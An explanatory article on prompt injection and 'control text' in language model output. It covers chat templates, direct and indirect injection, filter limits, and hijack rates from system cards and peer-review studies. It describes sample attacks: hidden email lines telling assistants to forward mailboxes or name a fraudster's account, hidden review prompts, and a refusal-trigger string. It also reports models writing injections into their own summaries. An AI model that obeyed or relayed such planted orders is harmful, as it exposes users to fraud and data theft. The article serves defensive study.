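# Prompt injection and control phrases in language model output

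## How chat text is framed and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes by predicting how a text will continue. The attacker puts an instruction into material the model will read, and the model follows it as though it came from someone authorised to give instructions. For example, an assistant that summarises email may open a stranger's message containing a line that tells it to forward the whole mailbox. The model may follow that instruction. It may also copy the line into its summary, where a colleague or a second program acts on it. Control text is text in a model's output that its next reader, whether a person, a program or another model, will treat as an instruction and not as content.

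Both problems start with the way a chat reaches the model, which differs a good deal from the chat on the screen.

### Tokens and the single sequence

A language model processes text as a sequence of numbers. Software first splits the text into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one, and each token has its own number in the model's vocabulary. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Nothing in that expression records who wrote each token, so marking one stretch as coming from the user and another from a web page requires more tokens in the sequence.

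Control tokens are reserved units of the vocabulary that mark structure, such as the start of a message or the end of a turn. A chat template is the fixed format that joins all the messages into one sequence. It places control tokens between the messages and gives each message a role, which is a label such as system, user, assistant or tool that marks who is supposed to have written it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for language models, stresses that chat models, like all models of this type, only "continue a sequence of tokens". The model learns the format in training. Two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, mark messages differently, and each would do far worse with the other's format.

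OpenAI has published the format of its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. In the format's simplest example, the user would see a question on the screen asking what 2 + 2 is and a reply saying that 2 + 2 = 4. The model's sequence holds the same exchange in nineteen pieces, eleven of which are control tokens.

| Stretch of the sequence | Pieces, in order | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
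| The question | a marker that opens a message; the word "user"; a marker that ends the header; the question; a marker that closes the message | the software |
| An opening for the reply | a marker that opens a message; the word "assistant" | the software |
| The model's reasoning | a marker that announces a channel; the word "analysis"; a marker that ends the header; a note that this is simple arithmetic; a marker that closes the message | the model |
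| The answer | a marker that opens a message; the word "assistant"; a marker that announces a channel; the word "final"; a marker that ends the header; the answer; a marker that ends generation | the model |

In the last row, the software wrote the first "assistant" label to start the reply. The model then closed its message, opened another and generated the second "assistant" label itself. The word "user" is also in its vocabulary, and the format would have allowed it there.

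### One turn, step by step

The software around the model, which builds its input, reads its output and runs its tools, is the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one that drives Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. (With a hosted model, part of the job falls to the provider's servers, which turn a list of messages into the final sequence.)

A turn begins when the harness collects the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request for the model. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ranks the roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The harness assigns these roles, and it can give the user role to text that the person did not type into the chat. Before the person's first request, for example, Codex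 inserts a user message that describes the working directory and the command shell, and it may insert another with instructions gathered from several sources.

The harness then fills in the chat template and ends it with an opening for the assistant, and the model generates text from there, one token at a time. Generation has no natural end, so the software applies a stop rule, which ends generation when the model produces one of certain control tokens. The gpt-oss format has two such tokens, one for a finished answer and one for a request to use a tool. The ordinary marker that closes a message does not stop generation, because the model also has to produce it between its reasoning and its answer.

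When the model finishes an answer, the harness shows the text to the user. A tool call is instead output in an agreed format that the harness carries out as an action. In OpenAI's example, the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a message whose header names a weather function and whose content gives the city in JSON, a plain-text format for data, and ends it with the tool-call token. The model has only written text at this point. The harness reads the function's name, runs the function, and adds a message under that name with the result, sunny and 20 degrees. It then adds another opening for the assistant and runs the model again on the whole, longer sequence. This repeats until the model writes a message for the user, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

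At the next turn, the harness sends the history again, though not necessarily word for word. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to replace the token that ended generation with the ordinary closing marker, and to drop the reasoning behind answers the user has already received. The history the harness sends is the model's only record of the conversation, including its own earlier replies.

### What keeps the model to its own role

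Because a language model works by continuing text, it can continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Hugging Face warns developers that this may happen if they leave out the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) turned this into a method. They gave Llama-3-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, only the markers that open a user message, and the model wrote a plausible user request. They collected 4 million such requests with the model's answers. They report that the method works even on models whose developers masked the user's text in training, that is, never scored the model on predicting it. The researchers suspect that models keep an implicit memory of the requests they saw, but do not pursue the question.

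Newer models can do this too, though unevenly. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open-weight models each answer a question, then added a user header and let the same model continue. They counted how often the continuation was a real reaction to the answer. When the software always took the most likely token, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models tested never produced such a reaction on a set of school mathematics problems. The models tended to restate the question or continue in the assistant's voice. With more random sampling, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 22% on the same problems. The study reasonably scores a restated question as a failure, since it tests whether models anticipate what a user would say. For control text, however, it is hardly a failure, because a task repeated under the user's label is presented as an instruction from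 the user.

A model can therefore write a user turn, but two things usually prevent it in normal use. Training makes the model unlikely to write a user header after an answer, and the stop rule usually ends generation before it could write one. Neither makes this impossible. A harness may miss a stop token or let a control token leak into the visible text. A model may also write a speaker's name in ordinary letters in the middle of an answer, which a stop rule based on control tokens will not detect.

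### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The same arrangement leaves the input vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text from a source without authority that a model follows as if it came from someone with authority. A hijack occurs when the model carries out the injected instruction.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. Warning the model in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks did not help. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole because developers were already building products by joining users' text to their own instructions, and he proposed the term "prompt injection". Most of the literature credits him with the term, but Willison (2025) credits a Twitter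 user, @himbodhisattva, who had written of "a prompt-injection attack" four months earlier.

Goodside's case is a direct injection, in which the attacker types the text. Users have authority over their own requests but not over the developer's rules, which a direct injection overrides. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the user. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) distinguish both from jailbreaking, in which someone, typically the user, tries to get a model to produce prohibited content. The categories overlap somewhat, since some jailbreaks pass off a user's text as the developer's.

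Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. In one attack, an instruction hidden from the user on a web page steered the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar when it read the page. Their taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker gains, such as stealing data, committing fraud, producing false summaries or disabling the model. They chose this over sorting by technique so that the taxonomy would outlast the models of 2023, and it largely has.

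### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A vulnerable website pastes the name a visitor types into a form directly into one of these commands. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by their own command, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the visitor's command. In Willison's example, that command deletes the table of users.

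Parameterised queries fix this flaw. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value. This works because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets a program determine exactly which characters belong to the command and which belong to a value.

Willison hoped language models could have the same separation, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots, and that injections in the data slot still worked. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, in a strict format, but another user soon found a text that got past them. Four days after his first post, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt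 injection. By April 2023, he thought the two-slot solution was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architecture of the time.

Natural language has no grammar that separates orders from content. "Send the report to Anna by Friday" is an order when a manager writes it to an assistant, but content when it appears in a letter that the assistant has to translate. Only the source and purpose of the sentence differ, and the model has to work these out from the surrounding text.

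The chat template partly separates instructions from data. A careful harness can ensure that untrusted text never becomes a control token, so the boundaries between messages are exact. But only the parsing software is guaranteed to respect them. Hofer and colleagues point out that inside the model, only markers distinguish system instructions from tool outputs, without "any architectural separation", and the same computation processes both. A database determines what is a command before it runs anything, whereas a model uses the role label as one more piece of evidence about what comes next, and other evidence can outweigh it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models assign a role to text more by how it sounds than by its label.

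For this reason, David C calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Engineers who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix, and he sees a good chance that none will ever come. He prefers to call the model a confusable deputy, meaning a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and he recommends that developers limit what it can do. His argument is based on how current models work, so it may not hold for every possible design. It also leaves room for enforcing the separation in ordinary code outside the model.

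### From what enters to what leaves

Most of this work treats injection as model input and studies whether the model obeys it, but even the early examples also involved the model's output. One of Willison's injections made GPT-3 print its own instructions. Greshake and colleagues foresaw email assistants that would read a message containing an injection and forward it, spreading the injection from one user to the next like a computer worm.

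In an agent, the model's output can become its own input. Bolin describes how Codex appends each of the model's messages to the input for the next turn, and how an early version replaced conversations that had grown too long with summaries written by the model. Willison reports that in 2026 OpenAI caught some of its models writing prompt injections into such summaries during training. No outsider had planted those instructions, so a filter on incoming text would not have caught them. They could only be caught by checking what the model wrote before the next reader acted on it.

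## When a phrase in model output counts as control text

Wording is a poor guide for anyone checking a model's output before the next reader acts on it, because the same sentence can be a command in one place and content in another. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) write in *The Devil is in the Context* that even a line in a single document can be content if the user asked for a summary, or a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. They therefore classify an injected instruction only in light of the user's task and the system around the model, including which sources that system trusts.

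Whether a phrase counts as control text also depends on the reader. An instruction to forward a mailbox is control text for an email agent that would obey it, but content for a researcher who collects such instructions. Unlike prompt injection as defined in *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, control text does not require an attacker. It is a much wider class, and most of it is harmless. Every tool call is control text for the harness, and an agent could not work without tool calls.

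### The three conditions

Control text is unsafe to relay to a particular reader in a particular situation if the reader would act on it, nobody with authority in that situation asked for the action, and the action would be harmful or unwanted there.

The first condition depends on what the reader can do and how it behaves. An order to forward a mailbox has no effect on a program that can only display text.

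Authority is harder to establish, because it comes from the people the reader works for, not from where the text appears. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They could not sort this text by wording, because a project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. They therefore called a text an attack only if it was meant to turn another party's agent against that party's interests. Of their 2,281 findings, 43 met this definition, and about two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents.

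Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the text alone who has authority. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the assistant should pay depends on whether the department head actually approved the refund, which the assistant can't confirm from the email.

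The third condition exists because agents constantly do things nobody asked for, such as opening a second file to answer a question, and most of these are fine. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives two cases that show where the condition becomes difficult to apply. In the first, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email orders the assistant to send the calendar without requesting a meeting, and the assistant obeys. The attacker learns only what a meeting request would have revealed. In the second, the attacker also orders the assistant to include a private reset code, which no genuine request would have produced. Dongol's criterion accepts the first disclosure and rejects the second because it counts only what an injection leaks beyond the task's normal behaviour. But Dongol grants that the assistant exceeded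 its authorisation in the first case too. Whether relaying that order was unsafe therefore depends on whether Alice minds, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

### Four kinds of control text

| Kind | Example | Reader that acts on it | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural syntax | A control token, a role label or a tool call | The harness | Ends a message, assigns a role or runs a tool |
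| Markup with side effects | An image link whose address contains private data | The program that displays the output | Requests the image and so sends the data |
| Order addressed to a model | A line in a summary that tells the next assistant to forward a mailbox | Another model, or the same model later | May carry out the order |
| Order addressed to a person | Advice to visit a certain website for newer information | The user | May visit the website |

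A program processes structural syntax and markup by fixed rules, so it acts whenever the characters match the format, whatever anyone meant by them. An order in ordinary language has no such format, so its effect depends on how a model or a person interprets it.

One attack can involve several kinds of phrase. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injections and defences, includes an example in its instructions for writing attacks that orders a model to send the user to a website because the document is out of date. If the attack works, the answer tells the user to visit the website, in the assistant's own voice, and no longer contains the order to the model.

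A role label can also belong to two kinds at once. If an email contains the word "system" in brackets, a well-written parser treats it as ordinary text, but a model may still treat it as a real label. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian classify such labels as false claims about the sender, like a forged signature.

### Quoting and commanding

A security tutorial may quote an injection word for word. Human readers can tell that the author is mentioning the command rather than giving it, because of the quotation marks, the surrounding explanation and the fact that the page is a tutorial. For them, the quotation is content. A model that summarises the tutorial should also treat it as content, but quotation marks are only a convention and can't prevent the model from following the quoted command. If the model does follow it, the quotation was control text for that model.

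Such quotations are common wherever programmers write. Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they excluded the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Of these false alarms, 29 quoted attacks in order to report or discuss them, and 53 were ordinary English that happened to match a phrase. Trained detectors have the same problem. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that one detector that did very well on standard tests still flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts.

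Translation is a harder case because a faithful translation has to repeat the command. If an accountant asks for an English version of a supplier's letter that contains an instruction for AI assistants to approve the attached invoice, that instruction may be the most important sentence in the letter. It is evidence of attempted fraud, and a translation without it would be false. But if the translation goes to an agent that can approve payments and would follow the instruction, relaying it is unsafe. In both cases the translating model correctly relays the instruction without following it, and the danger comes from the agent that acts on it.

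Translating an instruction also changes every word but keeps its meaning. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) recommends that defenders label attacks by their targets and effects, because a model can turn many different wordings into the same action.

Imperative sentences are not a warning sign by themselves. Nearly every sentence in a recipe is an instruction, and the recipe counts as control text because the cook acts on it, but it is harmless because she asked for it and wants the result. A defence that treats imperatives, or words that often accompany them, as a warning sign can reject harmless text. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that a model trained with a defence called StruQ refused ordinary documentation on how to ignore spacing differences between two files because the text contained the word "ignore".

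### One command, two origins

An administrator asks the model how to free disk space on a server, and the model answers with a shell command, an instruction typed to the operating system, that deletes old log files. The command is control text because the administrator or an agent will run it, but the administrator asked for the deletion and wants it.

Now the administrator asks for a summary of a web page that an attacker wrote. The page includes the same command, with a note that readers should run it before going further, and the model copies both into the summary. The command is identical, but running it this time deletes records that nobody asked to delete, possibly including traces of a break-in.

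In an awkward case between these two, a user asks for the command that installs a certain program, and the model finds one on a hostile page that installs something else. The user asked for an installation, but Chang and colleagues hold that any authority a source receives "remains bounded by the user's task", and the task was to install the genuine program. The request therefore covers only the installation the user had in mind, even if a page offers something else under the same name.

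Forbidding agents to act on anything they find in outside material would block legitimate work, though it would be simpler. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, point out that tool results often contain instructions the task requires, such as a notice to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. In one of their examples, an ordinary model fetched such a code and completed a password change the user had authorised. A model trained to resist injections stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to finish the job alone.

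### The string that made Claude refuse

Anthropic once published a string of letters and digits whose only purpose was to make its Claude models refuse. The company runs classifiers that can stop a reply partway through if they detect a policy violation. Developers need to check that their software handles this, and the string let them trigger a refusal without writing anything prohibited. The string was still in Anthropic's developer documentation in September 2025, but it was gone from the page *Streaming refusals* by May 2026 and is also absent from the November 2026 version, *Handle streaming refusals*. Frichette, who described a denial-of-service attack using the string in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, added a notice that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026 and that the string no longer works.

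While it worked, the string was clearly control text for Claude, even though it was not a sentence in any language. It began with a few English words that named its purpose and ended in a meaningless row of characters, so a person who read it had nothing to carry out. Whether it was unsafe depended on who had placed it:

- A developer who typed it into a test wanted the refusal.
- In *The Refusal String Attack*, clawtom (2026), an AI agent built on Claude, gives an account of a stranger who put it on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. Every scheduled run that fetched the page stopped without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours.
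- Olejnik warned in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that a document under audit could contain it, so that an automated assessment would end before the checks ran.

The blogger Aphyr added the string to every page of his site because he was tired of machine-written spam. A site's owner may reasonably decide which programs can read the site. But the string ended the visitor's whole conversation with Claude, which Aphyr had no authority to end, so it met all three conditions for that visitor's assistant. Aphyr and the visitor would probably disagree about whether the result was unwanted, which is why the second and third conditions have to refer to the people the reader serves.

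The patch also changed the string's status overnight. A model that copies it into a summary today passes on a historical curiosity.

### What falls outside the definition

Jailbreaking concerns what a model will produce. Fortune (2026) describes a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model in which a request to fix code led the model to find security flaws that an attacker could use. The user wanted that output and chose what to do with it, and no later reader treated the list of flaws as an instruction.

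Content can also be harmful without directing anyone. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists dangerous laboratory methods among the categories of requests that Anthropic's classifiers decline. Such a method may well consist of commands, but the harm comes from what it enables a willing reader to do. An order to forward an email thread gives nobody dangerous knowledge, but it is control text and can still be unsafe to relay.

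An ordinary hallucination is a false statement, such as a wrong date for a battle. It can misinform a reader, but it contains no instruction to follow. If a model invents a user message with an instruction to delete a file, and the harness or another model acts on it, the message is both a hallucination and control text.

Leaked system prompts look most like control text because they consist largely of instructions to a model. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from an Anthropic system prompt with instructions for how Claude should answer questions about a suspension of two Claude models in June 2026. A person who reads the passage has nothing to carry out, so leaking it to them is at most a breach of confidentiality. The same lines could change another assistant's answers if someone pasted them into its input.

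### The argument against filters that read only the text

These cases support a general argument that no filter can work on the string alone:

1. Such a filter receives only the text.
2. The same text can be safe for one reader and unsafe for another.
3. The filter must therefore make a mistake for one of them.

Such filters are in common use. The detectors that Shire and Kim tested receive a single string and return a verdict or a score, without information about earlier requests or what the model does next. The log-deleting command and the translated letter show that the second premise is true. If the filter can only pass or block, the conclusion follows, because the filter must return the same verdict on the same string.

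The argument does not establish how often the mistake occurs. Suppose the same text reaches a filter many times, and a fraction *p* of those occurrences is unsafe. If the filter blocks the text with probability *q*, it wrongly passes a fraction *p*(1 − *q*) of the occurrences and wrongly blocks (1 − *p*)*q*. The lowest possible total error rate is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which the filter reaches by either always blocking or always passing the text. For a string that is nearly always hostile, this is close to zero. Before the patch, a filter that removed Anthropic's test string from everything an agent fetched from the web would have done very little harm, and clawtom's harness gained such a filter. The argument is strong for sentences that appear in both honest and hostile messages, such as a request to confirm receipt of a contract.

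Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested sentences of this sort. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which in only one version claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply. Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had to distinguish the versions using only the email. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This test is partly unfair to the detectors, because their developers had trained them to recognise cruder attacks. In the other half of the experiment, the researchers paired each email with a user who had asked only for a summary, and then with one who had asked for replies. Sending a reply was right only in the second case. A detector that receives only the email gets the same input both times, so better training could not help it tell the two cases apart.

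### Two replies

Operators can object that they usually know who the reader is. A company that runs an email summariser knows whether its summaries go to a web page, a database or another model, and can build a filter for that destination. This is a good reply because it replaces the first premise with one in which the filter has information about the reader as well as the text. The filter would let the accountant see the translation but withhold it from the payment agent.

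Whether a phrase counts as control text is harder to judge when the text has several readers. Nakibly and Babo describe a bug report on the GitHub page of Google's Gemini command-line tool. The page displayed an ordinary complaint about a crash, but the raw text also had a hidden comment containing an instruction for the project's own agent to expose an access token. The maintainer and the agent both opened this report. An assistant's output can also reach several readers, when a user forwards a summary or a harness stores it for a later session.

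Knowing the reader also settles only the first condition. To judge authority, the filter needs the user's request and a reliable record of where the text came from, because the text may contain false claims about both. In another experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model keep rewriting emails to get an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a reply its user had not authorised. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. Most often, the successful rewrites included a made-up earlier message from the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that if an agent cannot tell an honest situation from a forged one, any rule must give it the same chance of acting in both. The proof does not show that such a pair always exists. Checking a sender's identity or asking the user can remove many of these pairs, but makes the agent less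 independent.

The other reply is that software can make formal syntax inert without interpreting it. Escaping, for instance, rewrites special characters so that a program displays them instead of acting on them. This option is missing from the argument, which was based on the assumption that a filter can only pass or block text. If the harness escapes an image link quoted in a security tutorial, the student can still read the link and the browser no longer requests the image. The filter gets the right result for both without any information about the reader.

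Removing syntax altogether is cruder but can also work. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks they had found against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When they stripped the invisible comments first, no model carried out any. The rule required no judgement about meaning. It would also have deleted the notes that projects leave for their own agents, which far outnumbered the attacks, so an operator has to decide whether those notes matter.

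This second reply works for structural syntax and markup if the reader is a program that follows a grammar. It does not work for orders in ordinary language, because their effect does not depend on particular characters. The supplier's order to approve the invoice is still an order after translation, and no rewriting would keep it readable for the accountant while guaranteeing that a payment agent ignores it.

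## How models repeat control text from their input

Many of the tasks people give a language model require it to repeat content from its input. A summary has to keep the original's names, dates and amounts, a translation has to keep its whole meaning, and someone who asks for the cancellation clause in a contract wants the exact wording. Developers train models on many examples of such tasks. A model that repeats an instruction from the source text is often doing what its user asked.

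### Why copying comes easily

Models learn to copy even before that, while learning to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Text repeats itself, and a surname on the first page of a report will probably come up again on the third. A model that can look up how a phrase continued earlier in the text predicts better, so training strengthens this ability.

The lookup uses attention, a computation that lets each position in the sequence draw on earlier ones. At every position the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Position i gives position j the weight

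aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where q is a query, k is a key, d is the length of those two lists, and m runs over all positions up to i. The weight is large when the query at i matches the key at j. Position i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a copying mechanism that uses attention twice. First, each position records the token just before it. Then an "induction head" at the current position attends to an earlier position whose record matches the current token, and makes the token there more likely to come next. For example, if an email has mentioned Harrow Joinery and the model has just written "Harrow", the head raises the probability of "Joinery" because "Harrow" preceded it earlier. The head needs only a match, so it can complete a command that a stranger put in the email as readily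 as a company's name. The researchers traced this mechanism in detail in small models but had only indirect evidence of how much large models depend on it. The mechanism also explains word-for-word copying better than translation, where the output shares few tokens with the source.

### Verbatim copy, paraphrase and advice

A model can repeat an order in three forms, and the order's origin is harder to trace in each successive one. A verbatim copy keeps the wording, so the reader can search for it in the source. It also keeps any words that show who the order was meant for, such as "AI assistants should". A paraphrase loses the wording but may still name the source, as in "the email says that". In the third form, the model restates the order as its own advice. An order to recommend a product becomes "I recommend this product", and the reader cannot tell that the advice came from someone else's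 order.

These forms can overlap. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an August 2025 article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, describes a test using a research paper with a hidden request for a good review. The AI search engine Perplexity strongly recommended accepting the paper, in the exact words of the hidden text. A search of the paper would have found that sentence, but in the review it looked like Perplexity's own judgement. ChatGPT at first recognised the paper as one known to contain hidden prompts and called this a serious breach of integrity. After a slight rewording of the prompt, it became far more enthusiastic.

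### One hidden line in three outputs

In an invented example, Maya pays the bills at a small firm and receives an invoice by email from Harrow Joinery. The visible text lists £4,200 due by 30 June, payable to an account ending in 1180. A fraudster has added, in white letters on a white background, a claim that Harrow has changed banks and an order for AI assistants to name an account ending in 7734 as the one to pay. Maya gives her assistant three different tasks.

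| Maya's request | What the assistant writes | What this shows about the line's origin |
|---|---|---|
| Quote everything the email says about payment | The visible payment details, followed by the hidden line in quotation marks | The line is in the email and addresses AI assistants |
| Summarise the email | Harrow Joinery asks for £4,200 by 30 June. It has changed banks, and the new account ends in 7734. | The change seems to come from Harrow |
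| Draft a reply | Thank you for your invoice. We have noted your new account ending in 7734 and will pay by 30 June. | Nothing, because the sentence is now in Maya's name |

The quotation gives Maya the best chance of catching the fraud. If she opens the email and cannot see the line her assistant quoted, she has good reason to phone the supplier.

The summary makes the change of bank look like ordinary news from Harrow. The assistant could only have mentioned that the line was invisible if its input included the email's formatting. Software that extracts the text of an email often discards colours and font sizes before the model reads it, which makes the hidden line look the same as the rest.

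Maya will probably check the draft for tone and send it. A colleague who later finds it in the sent messages will read a statement from their own firm that Harrow's account has changed, and may update the payment records. The real Harrow may receive the reply and would then notice the wrong account if the fraudster only forged its address, but nobody there will object if the fraudster controls its mailbox.

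### Obeying an order and passing it on

In the first output, the assistant relayed the order without being hijacked. The hidden line was an order to name the second account as the one to pay, but the assistant quoted it to Maya instead. In the summary, the assistant was hijacked and also relayed the order, because it told Maya to pay the fraudster's account. An assistant can also be hijacked without relaying the order. If the order had been to forward Maya's mailbox, the assistant could have done so and then written an ordinary summary.

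A refusal can also pass on an injected instruction. Suppose the assistant writes that it found an instruction to name a different account, quotes it, and adds that it did not comply. Maya learns about the attempted fraud. But as with the translated letter, a payment agent that reads the same text also receives the instruction, and it may or may not heed the warning that comes with it.

Models seem to rarely mention hidden instructions that they resist. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, had models grade 72 student papers and 72 research papers on a ten-point scale. They hid a demand for full marks at the beginning, middle or end, as either one sentence or a long paragraph, and had each model grade each version ten times. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly resisted, and their scores rose by about 2.6 percentage points on average. They mentioned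 the hidden text in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which hardly changed its scores, mentioned it in 0.1%.

Models may sometimes have failed to mention the message because they were instructed not to. The long paragraph included that instruction, and models mentioned the message in 0.6% of trials. The single sentence did not include it, and they still mentioned the message in only 2.3%. A clean-looking answer is therefore weak evidence that the input was clean.

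### How often models obey

Developers report hijack rates in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives the following success rates for single hijack attempts, all against models that reasoned before answering.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
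| Mixed agent tasks from the security firm Gray Swan | 0.5% | 0.2% | not given |
| Programming | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browsing the web | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

None of these tests measures whether a model passes injected text on to another reader. Anthropic defines a successful injection as one that makes the model follow the malicious instruction. The Gray Swan test checks for harmful actions such as leaking private data or moving money, and in the browser test a program checks whether the injection worked. A model that refused an injected instruction but quoted it in full to the next reader would pass. The card does mention a related problem. A review of its draft noted preliminary signs that Opus 5 passes on other agents' claims to users without checking them.

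The rates per attempt also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. In the programming test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and at least one attempt worked against Opus 5 without safeguards in 13 of them. On the Gray Swan test, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the success rate is 3.1% after one attempt and 20.0% after 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, or about 38% for Sol after 15 attempts. The reported figure is lower, which suggests that successes are concentrated in certain scenarios.

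The browser result attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. The card confirms this, but only for Opus 5 in Anthropic's auto mode, which combines probs that check incoming material for injections with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder also points out that the older Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 without safeguards, with 0.93% of attack attempts succeeding.

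The zero is mostly due to auto mode, which cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. Claude Mythos 5, which failed almost as often as Opus 4.8 when unprotected, also reached zero. The number of scenarios is fairly small, though. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty. Only half of auto mode's protection applies to relayed orders, because the classifier blocks tool calls and a sentence in a summary is not one.

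Results from different tests are hard to compare, and two tests of GPT-5.6 ranked its three versions in opposite orders. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported that indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On the Gray Swan test, which Anthropic ran on the same models, Luna was the most vulnerable, at 43.9% after 15 attempts, and Sol the least.

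### Hidden markers and links in peer reviews

The best evidence on how often hidden text shapes what a model writes comes from academic peer review. In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 100 computer science papers published before November 2022. They ran 5,600 trials, uploading the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini through the ordinary web pages, as a reviewer might. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%.

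One of the five types of instruction was for the chatbot to include a certain phrase in its review. The researchers had replaced some of the phrase's Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, which a simple script could detect but a person would not notice. This marker appeared in 90.25% of ChatGPT's reviews and 88.75% of Gemini's. These figures are the most convincing in the study because no reviewer would mix the alphabets this way by accident. They also show that the chatbots copied the phrase exactly, since correcting the spelling would have removed the marker.

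The chatbot was hijacked but relayed no order, because a marker of this kind doesn't tell anyone to do anything. A second type of instruction is closer to Maya's problem. It told the chatbot to send the user to a web address instead of writing a review, so the hidden order reached the user as advice from the assistant. The abstract by Torrielli and colleagues gives no separate success rate for this type, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (2025), Torrielli's own account of the study, gives rates only for the other four. If the overall rates weight all five types equally, the link instruction would have worked about 74% of the time on ChatGPT and 87% on Gemini, but the equal weighting is a guess.

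Hidden requests for praise succeeded in 92.88% of cases on ChatGPT and 85.63% on Gemini, but these figures are less informative because chatbots praise most papers anyway. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), GPT-4o reviewed papers five times with a hidden request and five times without one, and rated them very highly either way. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated* (2025) found that many models recommend accepting more than 95% of papers without any manipulation. Requests for harsh criticism are a better test because they go against this tendency, and they worked in 52.75% of cases on ChatGPT and 79% on Gemini.

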